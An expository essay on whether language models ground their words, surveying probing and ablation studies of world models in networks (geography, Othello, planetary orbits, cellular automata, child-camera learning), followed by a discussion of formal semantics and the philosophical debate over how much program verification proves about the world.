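The simplest experiment is to ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told 13 language models about an invented object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to make up a story about klubens and say what emotions a kluben might have. Each could score up to 60 points for qualities such as coherence, originality and style, and several commercial systems consistently did well. But klubens don't exist, so good answers can't show a connection to them. A system could score highly just by writing the way people write about warm, soft things.

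To learn more, researchers have to control what a system receives, or look at its internal states and change them to see what happens to the output.

### Two tokens for every word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave each word one token in the notes and a different token in speech. At the start of training, the two tokens for "book" were as unrelated as the tokens for "book" and "duck", so any link between them had to come from the training.

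The researchers then tested 100 common nouns in sentences that were not in the training text. In one, a note says that the child asked for a new book, and the child's speech begins "I love this". They measured the language model's surprisal at the spoken word "book", which is $-\log P(\text{book})$, the same quantity as the penalty in pre-training. They also measured it after replacing "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy". The difference is the grounding information gain:

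$$G = \log \frac{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{note about a book})}{P(\text{spoken "book"} \mid \text{note about a toy})},$$

averaged over ten contexts for each noun and 99 wrong nouns for each context. If the right note gives "book" a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one gives it 0.02, the gain is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the notes make no difference, it is zero.

In standard Transformer language models, surprisal after the right note kept falling during training, while surprisal after a wrong note soon levelled off, so the difference between the two grew.

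Wu and colleagues tested whether the gains could be explained by the two tokens for a noun such as "book" often appearing close together. They counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both tokens for each noun, and measured how well the counts predicted the gains. The counts became better predictors early in training but worse later, even though the gains were still growing. This makes it unlikely that the language models learned only which pairs of tokens occur together most often. It doesn't rule out subtler statistics, because a single count per noun is a crude summary of the text.

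### Switching off attention heads

A Transformer layer contains several attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wu and colleagues found that, in a 12-layer language model, the link from the notes to speech was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Some heads in those layers, which they called aggregate heads, sent information directly from the noun in the note to the point where the model was about to predict the spoken noun. In earlier layers they found gather heads, which brought information from the rest of the note to the noun.

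They then switched off the heads of each kind and measured the surprisal again. As a control, they switched off the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. These are the results after 20,000 training steps:

| Heads switched off | Surprisal at the right word |
|---|---|
| None | 4.77 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 |
| Random heads, as a control for these | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 |
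| Random heads, as a control for these | 4.79 |

Without the aggregate heads, surprisal rose by 0.85, which means the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. The gather heads did not matter here, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple.

The intervention shows that the language model uses this route from note to speech. The result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the aggregate heads partly by how much their attention affected the prediction, so removing those heads was likely to matter.

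One design, the LSTM, failed the test completely. It is an older kind of network that reads text from left to right and keeps a running summary. The four-layer LSTMs in this study had nearly the same surprisal after right and wrong notes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because an LSTM compresses what it has read and can't look up an earlier token by its content. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2, a newer design, also keeps a summary of limited size, and it passed.

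### Does a written environment count as the world?

Someone watched the child, decided she was holding a book, and wrote that down. A person had therefore connected the word to the thing before the note reached the language model. If all the books had been boxes and the observers had still written "book", training would have gone exactly the same way. The language model is like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, except that half of the dictionary is in a different script.

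Wu and colleagues partly concede this. They call the notes a proxy and say these experiments can be seen as studies of "symbol binding", meaning how symbols become connected to each other. That term describes the result better than "grounding" does.

The researchers also ran a version with photographs. A vision network that had learned only from images turned each photograph into a series of vectors, which replaced the notes. The speech was a series of written questions and answers about the photograph. The researchers made wrong versions of the photographs by using an image generator to replace the object with something else. The language model again predicted the right noun better from the right photograph, though the difference was smaller than with notes. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

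This is much closer to what people usually mean by a connection to the world. Light from the object affected the photograph, the photograph affects the system's output, and removing the object from the picture changes that output. But people chose the photographs and wrote the dialogues, and the system could not move around the object to see it from behind.

The researchers found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a much larger system that takes both images and text. They did not systematically test what happens when those heads are turned off. LLaVA's vision network had also learned from captions, so the vectors it produces already contain some information from language.

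### Maps of the world

A language model can also reflect the world without seeing any of it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave it the names of 39,585 places and recorded the internal vector $a$ that it produced for each. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity such as latitude from the vector:

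$$\text{latitude} \approx w \cdot a + b.$$

They fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some of the places and tested the formula on others. They did the same with years, using names of historical figures, titles of works of art, and news headlines. The scores below are for the largest version of Llama-2. A score of 1 means the probe's estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

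| Names | Score ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.746 |

The probe might have supplied some of the geography itself. If Llama-2 stored only which country each place is in, a probe trained on the coordinates of many French towns could learn to put anything French in the middle of France. It would then score well even with no map in the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. This share averaged 7% when the country was in the training data and 16% when it was not, compared with 50% expected by chance.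 The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the map is in the language model.

*More than Correlation* (2023) found similar maps in two other language models and suggested that the models had learned a spatial world model. But *World Properties without World Models* (2026) later found a good deal of geography in much simpler systems, static word vectors, which are an older kind that ignores context. For many common words, the closeness of the word's vector to a place name's vector correlated with the place's latitude or longitude, by as much as 0.45, though none of these words is a coordinate. The vectors sort places roughly by region just because people use different words when they write about different regions.

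*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically how a linear probe can recover the positions of things from a model's representations. It can do so if how often two words occur together depends in a regular way on the distance between the things they name. When the study removed all the information about how often the names of months occur together, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, presumably because other words go with particular times of year. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs of a similar loop for longitude, which fits the geography, since 179° east is next to 179° west.

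These results make the maps less surprising, but the maps still reflect the world. Text about Norway differs from text about Kenya partly because Norway and Kenya are different places. A probe detects a real correlation with the world, and the simpler systems show that a network can have this correlation without elaborate processing.

A probe can't show whether the network uses the information. A botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use that record. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also looked for individual neurons that respond to places or dates. They report that some basic interventions on these neurons support the view that Llama-2 uses this information.

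### Moving a piece on an invisible board

The best-known intervention of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The lists didn't include the board or the colours of the discs, but a probe could still identify the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. It misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the network was untrained.

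The researchers then altered the vectors so that the probe would read a disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never come up in a real game. So the network was using something like a board to choose its moves. Li's probe was a small neural network, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that a linear probe works as well if it reads squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

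Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas no amount of writing about a garden determines where every tree in it stands.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, questioned how much of the board such networks learn. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that works with boards should treat two such lists alike when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, gave a trained network a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. One score measured how well it gave the same label to lists that led to the same board, and another how well it gave different labels to lists that led to different boards. A perfect score on each is 1.

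A Transformer trained to play Othello scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. An untrained Transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game did not improve either score. Yet the trained network's first choice of move was legal at least about 90% of the time. This seems to be because it keeps only as much information about the board as it needs to find legal moves. When researchers retrained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

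Vafa and colleagues' result is compatible with Li's. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses a board-like state to predict legal moves, the task it learned. Vafa and colleagues found that the same state mostly didn't help with a different task.

The choice of test also affects which designs look good. Vafa and colleagues tested five designs on a much simpler world, in which something moves left and right along a line of five positions. The LSTM did best, although it was the one that failed in Wu's study.

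### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment was about planets. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many things besides orbits. The question was whether a network that learns to predict orbits ends up like Kepler or like Newton.

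The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a Transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force for 1% of the points in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

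In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's forces in each of five samples. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

which ignores the distance and one of the masses. As a control, they gave another system the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the search recovered Newton's law. (The odd formulas don't mean that the network was calculating cosines of cosines. The search has to return something, and these were the best fits to bad answers.)

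In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment, but used a linear probe to look for the force without changing the trained network, and tested this on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
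| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

The star had the same mass in every retraining example. Internò and colleagues found that retraining on such narrow data changed the network's deeper layers and removed information about the planets' speed and distance from the star.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original networks predicted badly, and a linear probe detected almost no trace of the target energy. After retraining, the correlation was 0.71, but only because the network had learned the new task.

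This is a serious objection to Vafa and colleagues' method, but it doesn't show that the network had discovered Newton's law. Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe by seeing which did best on the same 50 test sets, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. A probe also can't show that the network uses the force to predict where the planet will go.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give a further reason to doubt it. They first asked why Vafa's network had trouble. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and neighbouring tokens started with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from scratch that position 3,000 is next to position 3,001. A linear probe could recover positions from the token vectors only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, so distances between planets would have been imprecise too.

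Liu and colleagues then trained networks on plain numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions each network could use.

| Past positions available | Probe for the force ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

One network was given only two positions, too few to fit an ellipse, and it learned to compute something very close to Newton's gravitational force. A second network, given a hundred positions, fitted the ellipse, as Kepler did, and made better predictions than the first.

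A probe for the force scored about 0.9 even in the Kepler-like network. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83. The two studies used different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one might expect a score like theirs from a network that works with ellipses. The most plausible reading of all three studies is that Vafa's network tracked the planets well and contained a fair amount of information about the force, but didn't rely on Newton's law.

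Different internal representations can produce equally accurate predictions, so a language model can predict sentences about trees very well without representing trees the way a botanist would.

### Nearly right is often wrong

A network can also learn most of a rule and still fail when it has to apply the rule many times. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests this in tiny artificial worlds, each an 8 by 8 grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. That gives 2 × 9 = 18 possible situations, so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible rules. Guo and Liu used half of the rules for training and the other half for testing.

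A network received eight steps of a world with an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. In each test world, the steps it received contained all the information needed for the prediction. A run counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

An ordinary image-processing network got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the runs. The best existing system in the comparison got 99.8% of the cells right and completed 64.2% of the runs. A system like those used to generate video, which works out all eight steps together, completed no runs.

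If the first network's errors had been scattered at random, it would have completed almost no runs, since $0.963^{512}$ is about 4 in a billion. It must have got some runs entirely right and made many mistakes in others. It completed only 22.6% of runs even with rules it had met in training, so unfamiliar rules weren't the main difficulty. When the researchers trained it on a single rule, it was perfect, so it could carry out a rule but was bad at identifying which rule a run followed.

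One Transformer's score rose from 25.8% to 99.9% after a small change to its input, which added the cell's neighbourhood from one step before to each token. The Transformer had been bad at linking a situation to what happened next, and the change put both in the same token. This kind of failure may therefore come from how a network receives information rather than from a limit on what it can learn.

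These networks were thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot and learned only from grids, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a chatbot would do. But the warning about scoring applies to any system. For example, a description of a forest could get 96% of the details right and still be useless to someone trying to walk through it.

### What people know by sight and touch

Language may convey some parts of a concept better than others. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this by having chatbots rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated in two earlier surveys. The questions covered feelings and other qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is; the senses, such as how much people experience it by sight or smell; and action, such as how much they experience it with their hands or feet.

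The chatbots' ratings matched people's most closely on the first group of questions, less closely on the senses, and least closely on actions. For example, a chatbot would probably be better at judging how pleasant people find trees than how much of their body they use to interact with one.

The researchers also compared chatbots that had learned only from text (GPT-3.5 and PaLM) with two that had also learned from images (GPT-4 and Gemini). GPT-4 and Gemini matched people better, particularly on questions related to vision. This fits the idea that images supply something text leaves out. But these two models were also newer and more capable, so images may not explain all of the difference.

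Ratings are an indirect measure of a concept. A system might learn from text that people say they experience trees by touch, and give the right number without any information about bark. Or it might have that information but use the rating scale badly. People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, so a poor match with sighted people's ratings on one sense needn't mean the rest of a concept is missing.

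### One child's recordings

Chatbots learn from far more text and pictures than any child encounters. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and his colleagues asked how much a neural network could learn from what one child saw and heard. A boy in Australia had occasionally worn a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking life in that period. Their network learned to give similar vectors to a video frame and the speech heard at that moment, and different vectors to frames and speech from different moments.

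To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the boy's recordings, one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they trained the same network with the speech and frames mismatched, it scored 26.7%, which shows that the original network had learned from what was in view when people spoke. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7% on the same test.

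The network did much worse with things the boy had not seen. When tested on 64 words with clean pictures of new objects, it averaged 34.7%, so it can't have been far above chance on many of the words. It had learned to match "ball" to the balls in one house better than to balls in general. The test also covered only names for things that can be photographed, which excludes most verbs and all abstract words like "idea".

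In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake repeated the work with more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings differed in how they learned, but all learned to match words with objects, so the original result was not specific to one household.

The study shows that a fairly simple learner can pick up some first words from a child's own experience, without inborn assumptions such as the whole-object bias. It doesn't show that children learn this way. The network saw the same recordings many times, while a child lives through each moment once. A child can also point at a tree, pull off a leaf and ask what it is, which the network couldn't do.

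### Correlation, use, robustness and reference

These experiments are easy to overinterpret because one kind of success seems to imply another, so the table separates three things a study might show. "Correlation" means that a system's states or outputs vary with something outside it. "Use" means that changing a state changes the system's behavior as one would expect if it used the information in that state. "New cases" means that the system also succeeds on cases it wasn't trained on.

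| Study | Correlation | Use | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, notes | Only with other people's notes | Yes | New sentences, familiar nouns |
| Wu and colleagues, photographs | With objects in photographs | Yes | Not the main question |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | With places and dates | Some evidence | Partly, for countries left out |
| Li and others, Othello | With the board | Yes | Yes, including impossible boards |
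| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | With planets' positions | Not tested | New solar systems, but not new tasks |
| Internò and colleagues | With the force | Not tested | Yes, for the probe |
| Guo and Liu | With most cells | Not tested | Rarely, until they changed the inputs |
| Vong and colleagues | With things the boy saw | Not tested | Weak |

The table has no column for reference because none of these studies measured it. A speaker can do badly on all three measures and still refer, as Putnam did when he talked about elms without being able to recognise one. According to Harnad, a system that had never acted on anything could do well on all three and still have no grounded words.

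The results are relevant to reference for anyone who already has a theory of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, hold that a state must carry information about trees to refer to them. Applying their theory requires evidence that the state correlates with trees, and the maps inside Llama-2 suggest that training on text can produce this kind of correlation for places. It also requires evidence about what training selected the state to do, which neither probes nor interventions provide.

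Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) distinguishes weak from strong referential semantics. Words have the weak kind if they are suitably connected to some *representation* of the world, such as the states of a vision network, and the strong kind if they are connected to the world itself. He thinks there is experimental support for at least the weak kind, because researchers can line up language models' vectors with representations from other sources. Getting from there to the strong kind also requires a link between those representations and the things they represent, such as between a picture of a tree and the tree itself.

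## What can formal semantics prove about a program and the world?

Experiments on language models leave open what connects a representation of a tree to the tree itself. Logicians have a mathematical theory of how symbols relate to the things they stand for, which might explain the connection. Computer scientists use the same theory to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Since the 1970s, they and several philosophers have debated how much such a proof can show about the world.

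### "Every tree is tall"

In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for the sentences of a formal language. His method works out whether a sentence is true in a given structure, that is, for some chosen objects and extensions. Take a garden that contains an oak, a bonsai and a lamp post, and give two words these extensions:

$$\text{tree} = \{\text{oak}, \text{bonsai}\} \qquad \text{tall} = \{\text{oak}, \text{lamp post}\}$$

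To find out whether "Every tree is tall" is true in this structure, we first rewrite it as "For every object $x$, if $x$ is a tree, then $x$ is tall":

$$\forall x\,(\text{Tree}(x) \rightarrow \text{Tall}(x)).$$

In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. We can now check the objects one at a time.

| Object | In "tree"? | In "tall"? | "If it is a tree, it is tall" |
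|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Yes | Yes | True |
| Bonsai | Yes | No | False |
| Lamp post | No | Yes | True |

"Every" requires the last column to be true throughout. The bonsai fails, so the sentence is false.

Tarski doubted that his method would work for everyday language. Around 1970, Richard Montague argued that English could be treated much like a logician's language, and wrote rules that follow English grammar directly. Each word contributes a set or a function, and the grammar determines how they combine. "Every" takes two sets and gives "true" if the first lies inside the second:

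$$\text{every}(A)(B) = \text{true} \iff A \subseteq B.$$

"Tree" supplies $A$ and "is tall" supplies $B$. The bonsai is in $A$ but not in $B$, so the answer is again "false". A sentence with "some" is true if the two sets overlap, and a sentence with "no" is true if they don't. A few such rules cover an unlimited number of sentences, because speakers can always combine words into longer sentences.

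Logicians are usually more interested in what holds in every structure than in one garden. If "Every tree is tall" and "Al is a tree" are both true in a structure, then "Al is tall" is true there too, whatever "tree" applies to. We can prove that one sentence does *not* follow from another by finding a structure where the second is true and the first is false. In our garden, some tree is tall but not every tree is, so "Every tree is tall" doesn't follow from "Some tree is tall".

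### Who put the bonsai in the set?

We had to stipulate that a bonsai is a tree, because the calculation could not settle it. If we had left the bonsai out of the extension of "tree", "Every tree is tall" would have been true.

John Wentworth based a complaint on this when readers discussed his 2024 post on semantics. He said that using structures as the foundation of semantics leaves out the real world, so the theory can only answer questions that don't involve the world, such as how a sentence's truth depends on its grammar. One reader gave the example that you can't learn from formal semantics what "tiger", "boy" or "eats" means, but you can learn that in "Tiger eats boy" the tiger does the eating. The reader had assumed that people in the field knew about this limit.

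A reader defending linguistics answered that research on meaning is enormous and varied, including computational work, some of it Bayesian like Wentworth's own, and studies of how listeners use context to infer what a speaker means. Someone else mentioned Massimo Warglien and Peter Gärdenfors, who treat meanings as regions in speakers' mental spaces and ask when two speakers' regions can be aligned. Wentworth replied that the computational work he had seen extracted meanings from collections of text, so it produced only relations between words. He said he would be glad to learn of exceptions.

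The defender's claim about the field and Wentworth's claim about structures were both right. But Wentworth's claim counts against Montague's theory only if the theory was supposed to explain why "tree" applies to trees, which is a question for metasemantics.

### A program with a proof

Programming languages have a semantics too. The extension of "is taller than" is a set of pairs of objects, and in the simplest approach the meaning of a program is a set of pairs of memory states, one from before the program runs and one from after.

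Suppose a drone has to fly over a wood. It has a list of $n$ tree heights in metres, finds the largest, and flies ten metres higher than that. This program finds the largest number:

```
tallest := h[1]
i := 2
while i ≤ n:
    if h[i] > tallest then tallest := h[i]
    i := i + 1
```

A precondition is what must be true before the program starts. Here the list must contain at least one number, so $n \geq 1$. A postcondition is what must be true when it finishes, in this case that `tallest` is the largest number on the list. The two conditions together are the program's specification. If $P$ is the set of states that satisfy the precondition, $Q$ the set that satisfy the postcondition, and $[\![C]\!]$ the set of pairs that is the program's meaning, the program meets its specification when

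$$\text{for every } (s, s') \in [\![C]\!], \text{ if } s \in P \text{ then } s' \in Q.$$

This has the same form as "Every tree is tall", but it has infinitely many cases, so nobody can check them one by one. The proof instead relies on the fact that every time the computer reaches the line beginning with "while", `tallest` is the largest of the first $i - 1$ numbers.

1. The first time, $i$ is 2 and `tallest` is the first number, so the statement is true.
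2. If the statement is true and the loop runs again, the computer compares `tallest` with number $i$ and keeps the larger. `tallest` is now the largest of the first $i$ numbers. Adding 1 to $i$ makes the original statement true again.
3. The loop stops when $i$ reaches $n + 1$. The statement then amounts to the postcondition.

The loop must stop eventually, because $i$ goes up by 1 each time.

According to John McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct by this method long before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967. *Program Verification* explains that for longer programs, someone attaches such statements to chosen points and then proves a series of formulas about the steps from each point to the next.

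Trees don't appear in the proof about the drone's program. Every step would still hold if the list contained the heights of lamp posts or the ages of the foresters, much as every sentence kept its truth value when Putnam shuffled the things it was about. Even with the proof, the drone could crash into a radio mast that is taller than any tree in the wood but was left off the list because it isn't a tree.

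### The moon over Greenland

A similar error occurred in a much more dangerous system on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report because the system was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

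Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, addressed a conference on accidental nuclear war in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

Smith's argument starts from how people design programs. They describe part of the world in simplified terms, then write the program in those terms. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by the metal in them and allow a fixed time for crossing. Bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the lights, and Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the other road's light turned green. Each system relied on a model of the world that left out the bicycle or the slow tractor.

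Smith thought that every world model must leave things out, because nobody could think or act if they had to consider everything. But actions take place in the full world. A doctor injects a drug into a patient, not into a description of the patient's weight and age. The drone likewise flies through the wood itself, including whatever the list omits.

Smith argued that model theory, the mathematical study of structures, covers only the relation between a program and its world model. He held that no theory explained how the world model relates to the world, and that systems commonly fail at this point. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, but people write both in terms of the same world model. Designers who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too, so the program could have met the specification and still raised the alarm.

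Smith wanted to call such proofs demonstrations of "relative consistency", because they show only that two formal descriptions are compatible. Even in arithmetic, a specification can fail to capture what someone wants. Suppose you ask for a program that takes a number $C$ and finds $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. You give it 14, expecting 2 and 7, and it returns 1 and 14. You add that neither $A$ nor $B$ may be 1, and the new program returns −1 and −14. You could prove that each program meets its specification.

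Simulations have the same limitation, since programmers build them from world models too. If a simulated wood contains only the trees on the list, it can't show whether the drone would hit a mast.

### Learning from a near miss

Acting in the world can reveal that a world model is wrong. Smith's example is a factory robot that locates a wheel on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. If the claw closes on nothing, the robot's sensors can register the failure and it can try again. He added that such learning requires suitable sensors, an ability to judge and revise, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". A drone with a camera might detect the mast in time and add it to the list. But only a nuclear war could have realistically tested the missile defence system that the United States was planning in 1985.

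Feedback also needs a standard of success, and Smith doubted that a large project has only one. In his example, the people want peace, which the President takes to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar, the computer companies have to respond to six radar patterns, and the engineers build amplifiers. A technician then writes a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four on a particular wire. Everyone in this chain could do exactly what they were asked without bringing the people peace, and a proof about the technician's program would concern only the voltages.

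### Can anyone verify a program?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis questioned how much confidence proofs about programs deserve. Mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, look for mistakes in it and use the result. But proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anyone reads them. They also pointed out that real programs keep changing and often have very complicated specifications.

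Leslie Lamport replied to "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" in a *Letter to the Editor*, saying that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He objected that it compared sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive supporters of verification, though he admitted there were quite a few of those. The paper's point about readers is weaker now that computers can check long proofs, but its point about complicated and changing specifications still holds, because a computer can't check that a specification is the one people need.

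*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), by the philosopher James Fetzer, caused a much bigger row. Fetzer accepted that one can prove things about algorithms, as abstract procedures. But he argued that a program running on a machine is a physical cause of physical events, and that observation can never establish such things with the certainty of a proof. His worry was about the computer's chips, rather than about things outside the computer, such as Smith's moon. Some computer scientists wrote to the journal accusing its editor of irresponsibility for publishing him. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young gave a better answer. They argued that the gap between a physical circuit and its mathematical description is small, and that anyone who thinks such gaps are fatal must also give up physics.

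Both sides argued over a remark by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The full remark, quoted in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, refers to running the program "in any given environment". The same page quotes Hoare as expecting confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which concedes much of Fetzer's point.

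The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, said that both sides of the debate tended to commit the Fallacy of Identification, which is confusing a mathematical description with the thing it describes. He regarded verification as applied mathematics. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge without claiming to have proved that the bridge will stand, and their calculations are still useful if the description fits the bridge well enough. He thought descriptions of computers fit unusually well because people design computers and know how they work.

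Barwise was more worried about a computer's surroundings. Proving that an entire system will do its job also requires describing its users and everything else it will encounter. He wrote that describing a computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with describing a user's beliefs and habits. His conclusion was therefore close to Smith's, though he was more hopeful about the value of verifying the program itself.

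Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, wrote in her 2020 column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes this alongside her statement that verification can show only that two formal descriptions are consistent, and notes how closely her view matches Smith's. If she is right about accidents, better proofs about code would prevent few of them. But her claim may partly reflect programmers' success at removing ordinary mistakes from code, which increases the share of accidents caused by bad requirements even if the total falls.

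### Counting past two billion

The computer scientist Reiner Hähnle thinks Fetzer confused programs with code. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) uses "program" for a mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a machine. Nobody can prove that code will work, because a chip may overheat or a cable may come loose. Fetzer inferred that nobody can verify programs either, which Hähnle calls "Fetzer's fallacy". He argues that the gap between programs and code is small in practice, because the software that turns programs into code rarely introduces mistakes, and computers detect and correct many faults in memory and communication.

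But Hähnle doesn't think a program has a single meaning by itself. One of his examples is a short Java program for adding one to a whole number. Java stores the number in 32 binary digits, so the largest it can represent is $2^{31} - 1$, or 2,147,483,647. If you give the program that number, it returns −2,147,483,648 instead of 2,147,483,648.

Whether the program is correct depends on what it is for. Someone counting the trees in a wood can ignore the limit and treat the numbers as ordinary whole numbers, but someone counting all the trees on Earth, about three trillion, can't. Hähnle calls the intended use the application context, and says that a proof makes sense only once somebody has chosen one. The choice determines how detailed the semantics has to be. For example, his program also prints the number, but a proof might reasonably leave out the printing unless it matters for the intended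 use.

This answers Fetzer well, but it does not solve Smith's problem. Choosing an application context means deciding which features of the world to include, and the radar's designers made such a choice when they left out the moon.

### Does leaving something out make a description false?

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) disputed Smith's claim that abstraction always does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin argued that omitting a detail is not the same as getting it wrong. His statement that his jacket is red can be true without mentioning the jacket's size. A scale model of an aeroplane does get a detail wrong, because it has its own length, which differs from the aeroplane's. Ladkin thought Smith had treated all descriptions as if they were scale models.

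He also objected to the idea that a world model always stands between a specification and the world. A logician can read "every" as ranging over everything there is, instead of over the objects in some structure. "Every tree is tall" is then true or false depending on the actual trees. But this reading helps only if "tree" already applies to trees, and the logic doesn't explain how the word came to apply to them.

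Ladkin took his other argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If people had access only to their world models, they couldn't tell whether those models fitted anything, or even that a model aeroplane represents an aeroplane and not a turnip. Since people can tell, they must have some access to the world itself, so they should sometimes be able to write specifications about it directly.

Ladkin is right that an incomplete description can be entirely true. In the drone example, "The tallest tree in the wood is 30 metres high" may be true. The problem arises when someone then relies on "Nothing in the wood is higher than 30 metres", which is a claim about everything in the wood and is false if one taller mast has been forgotten. At Thule, too, the mistake was assuming that nothing except missiles would produce such a signal. Berkeley's argument doesn't remove this difficulty, because although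 a forester can walk through the wood and see the mast, her seeing it is not a step in a proof.

Ladkin and Smith disagree less about practice. Ladkin accepted that requirements are the weak point, and Smith allowed that mathematics is a special case because its subject matter is abstract. A program that only has to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers does not need a model of the physical world. Smith also said that proofs are useful because people who try to construct one have to spell out their world model and often find mistakes in doing so.

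### Proofs with their assumptions attached

Ladkin suggested accounting for hardware failure by proving that "either the hardware has failed or $P$", rather than that the system will do $P$. If the drone then picks a number that isn't the largest on its list, the owner knows that the hardware needs repair, not the program. Similarly, one can prove that an aircraft will behave in a certain way *if* the pilots follow the manual, and rely on training and supervision to ensure that they do.

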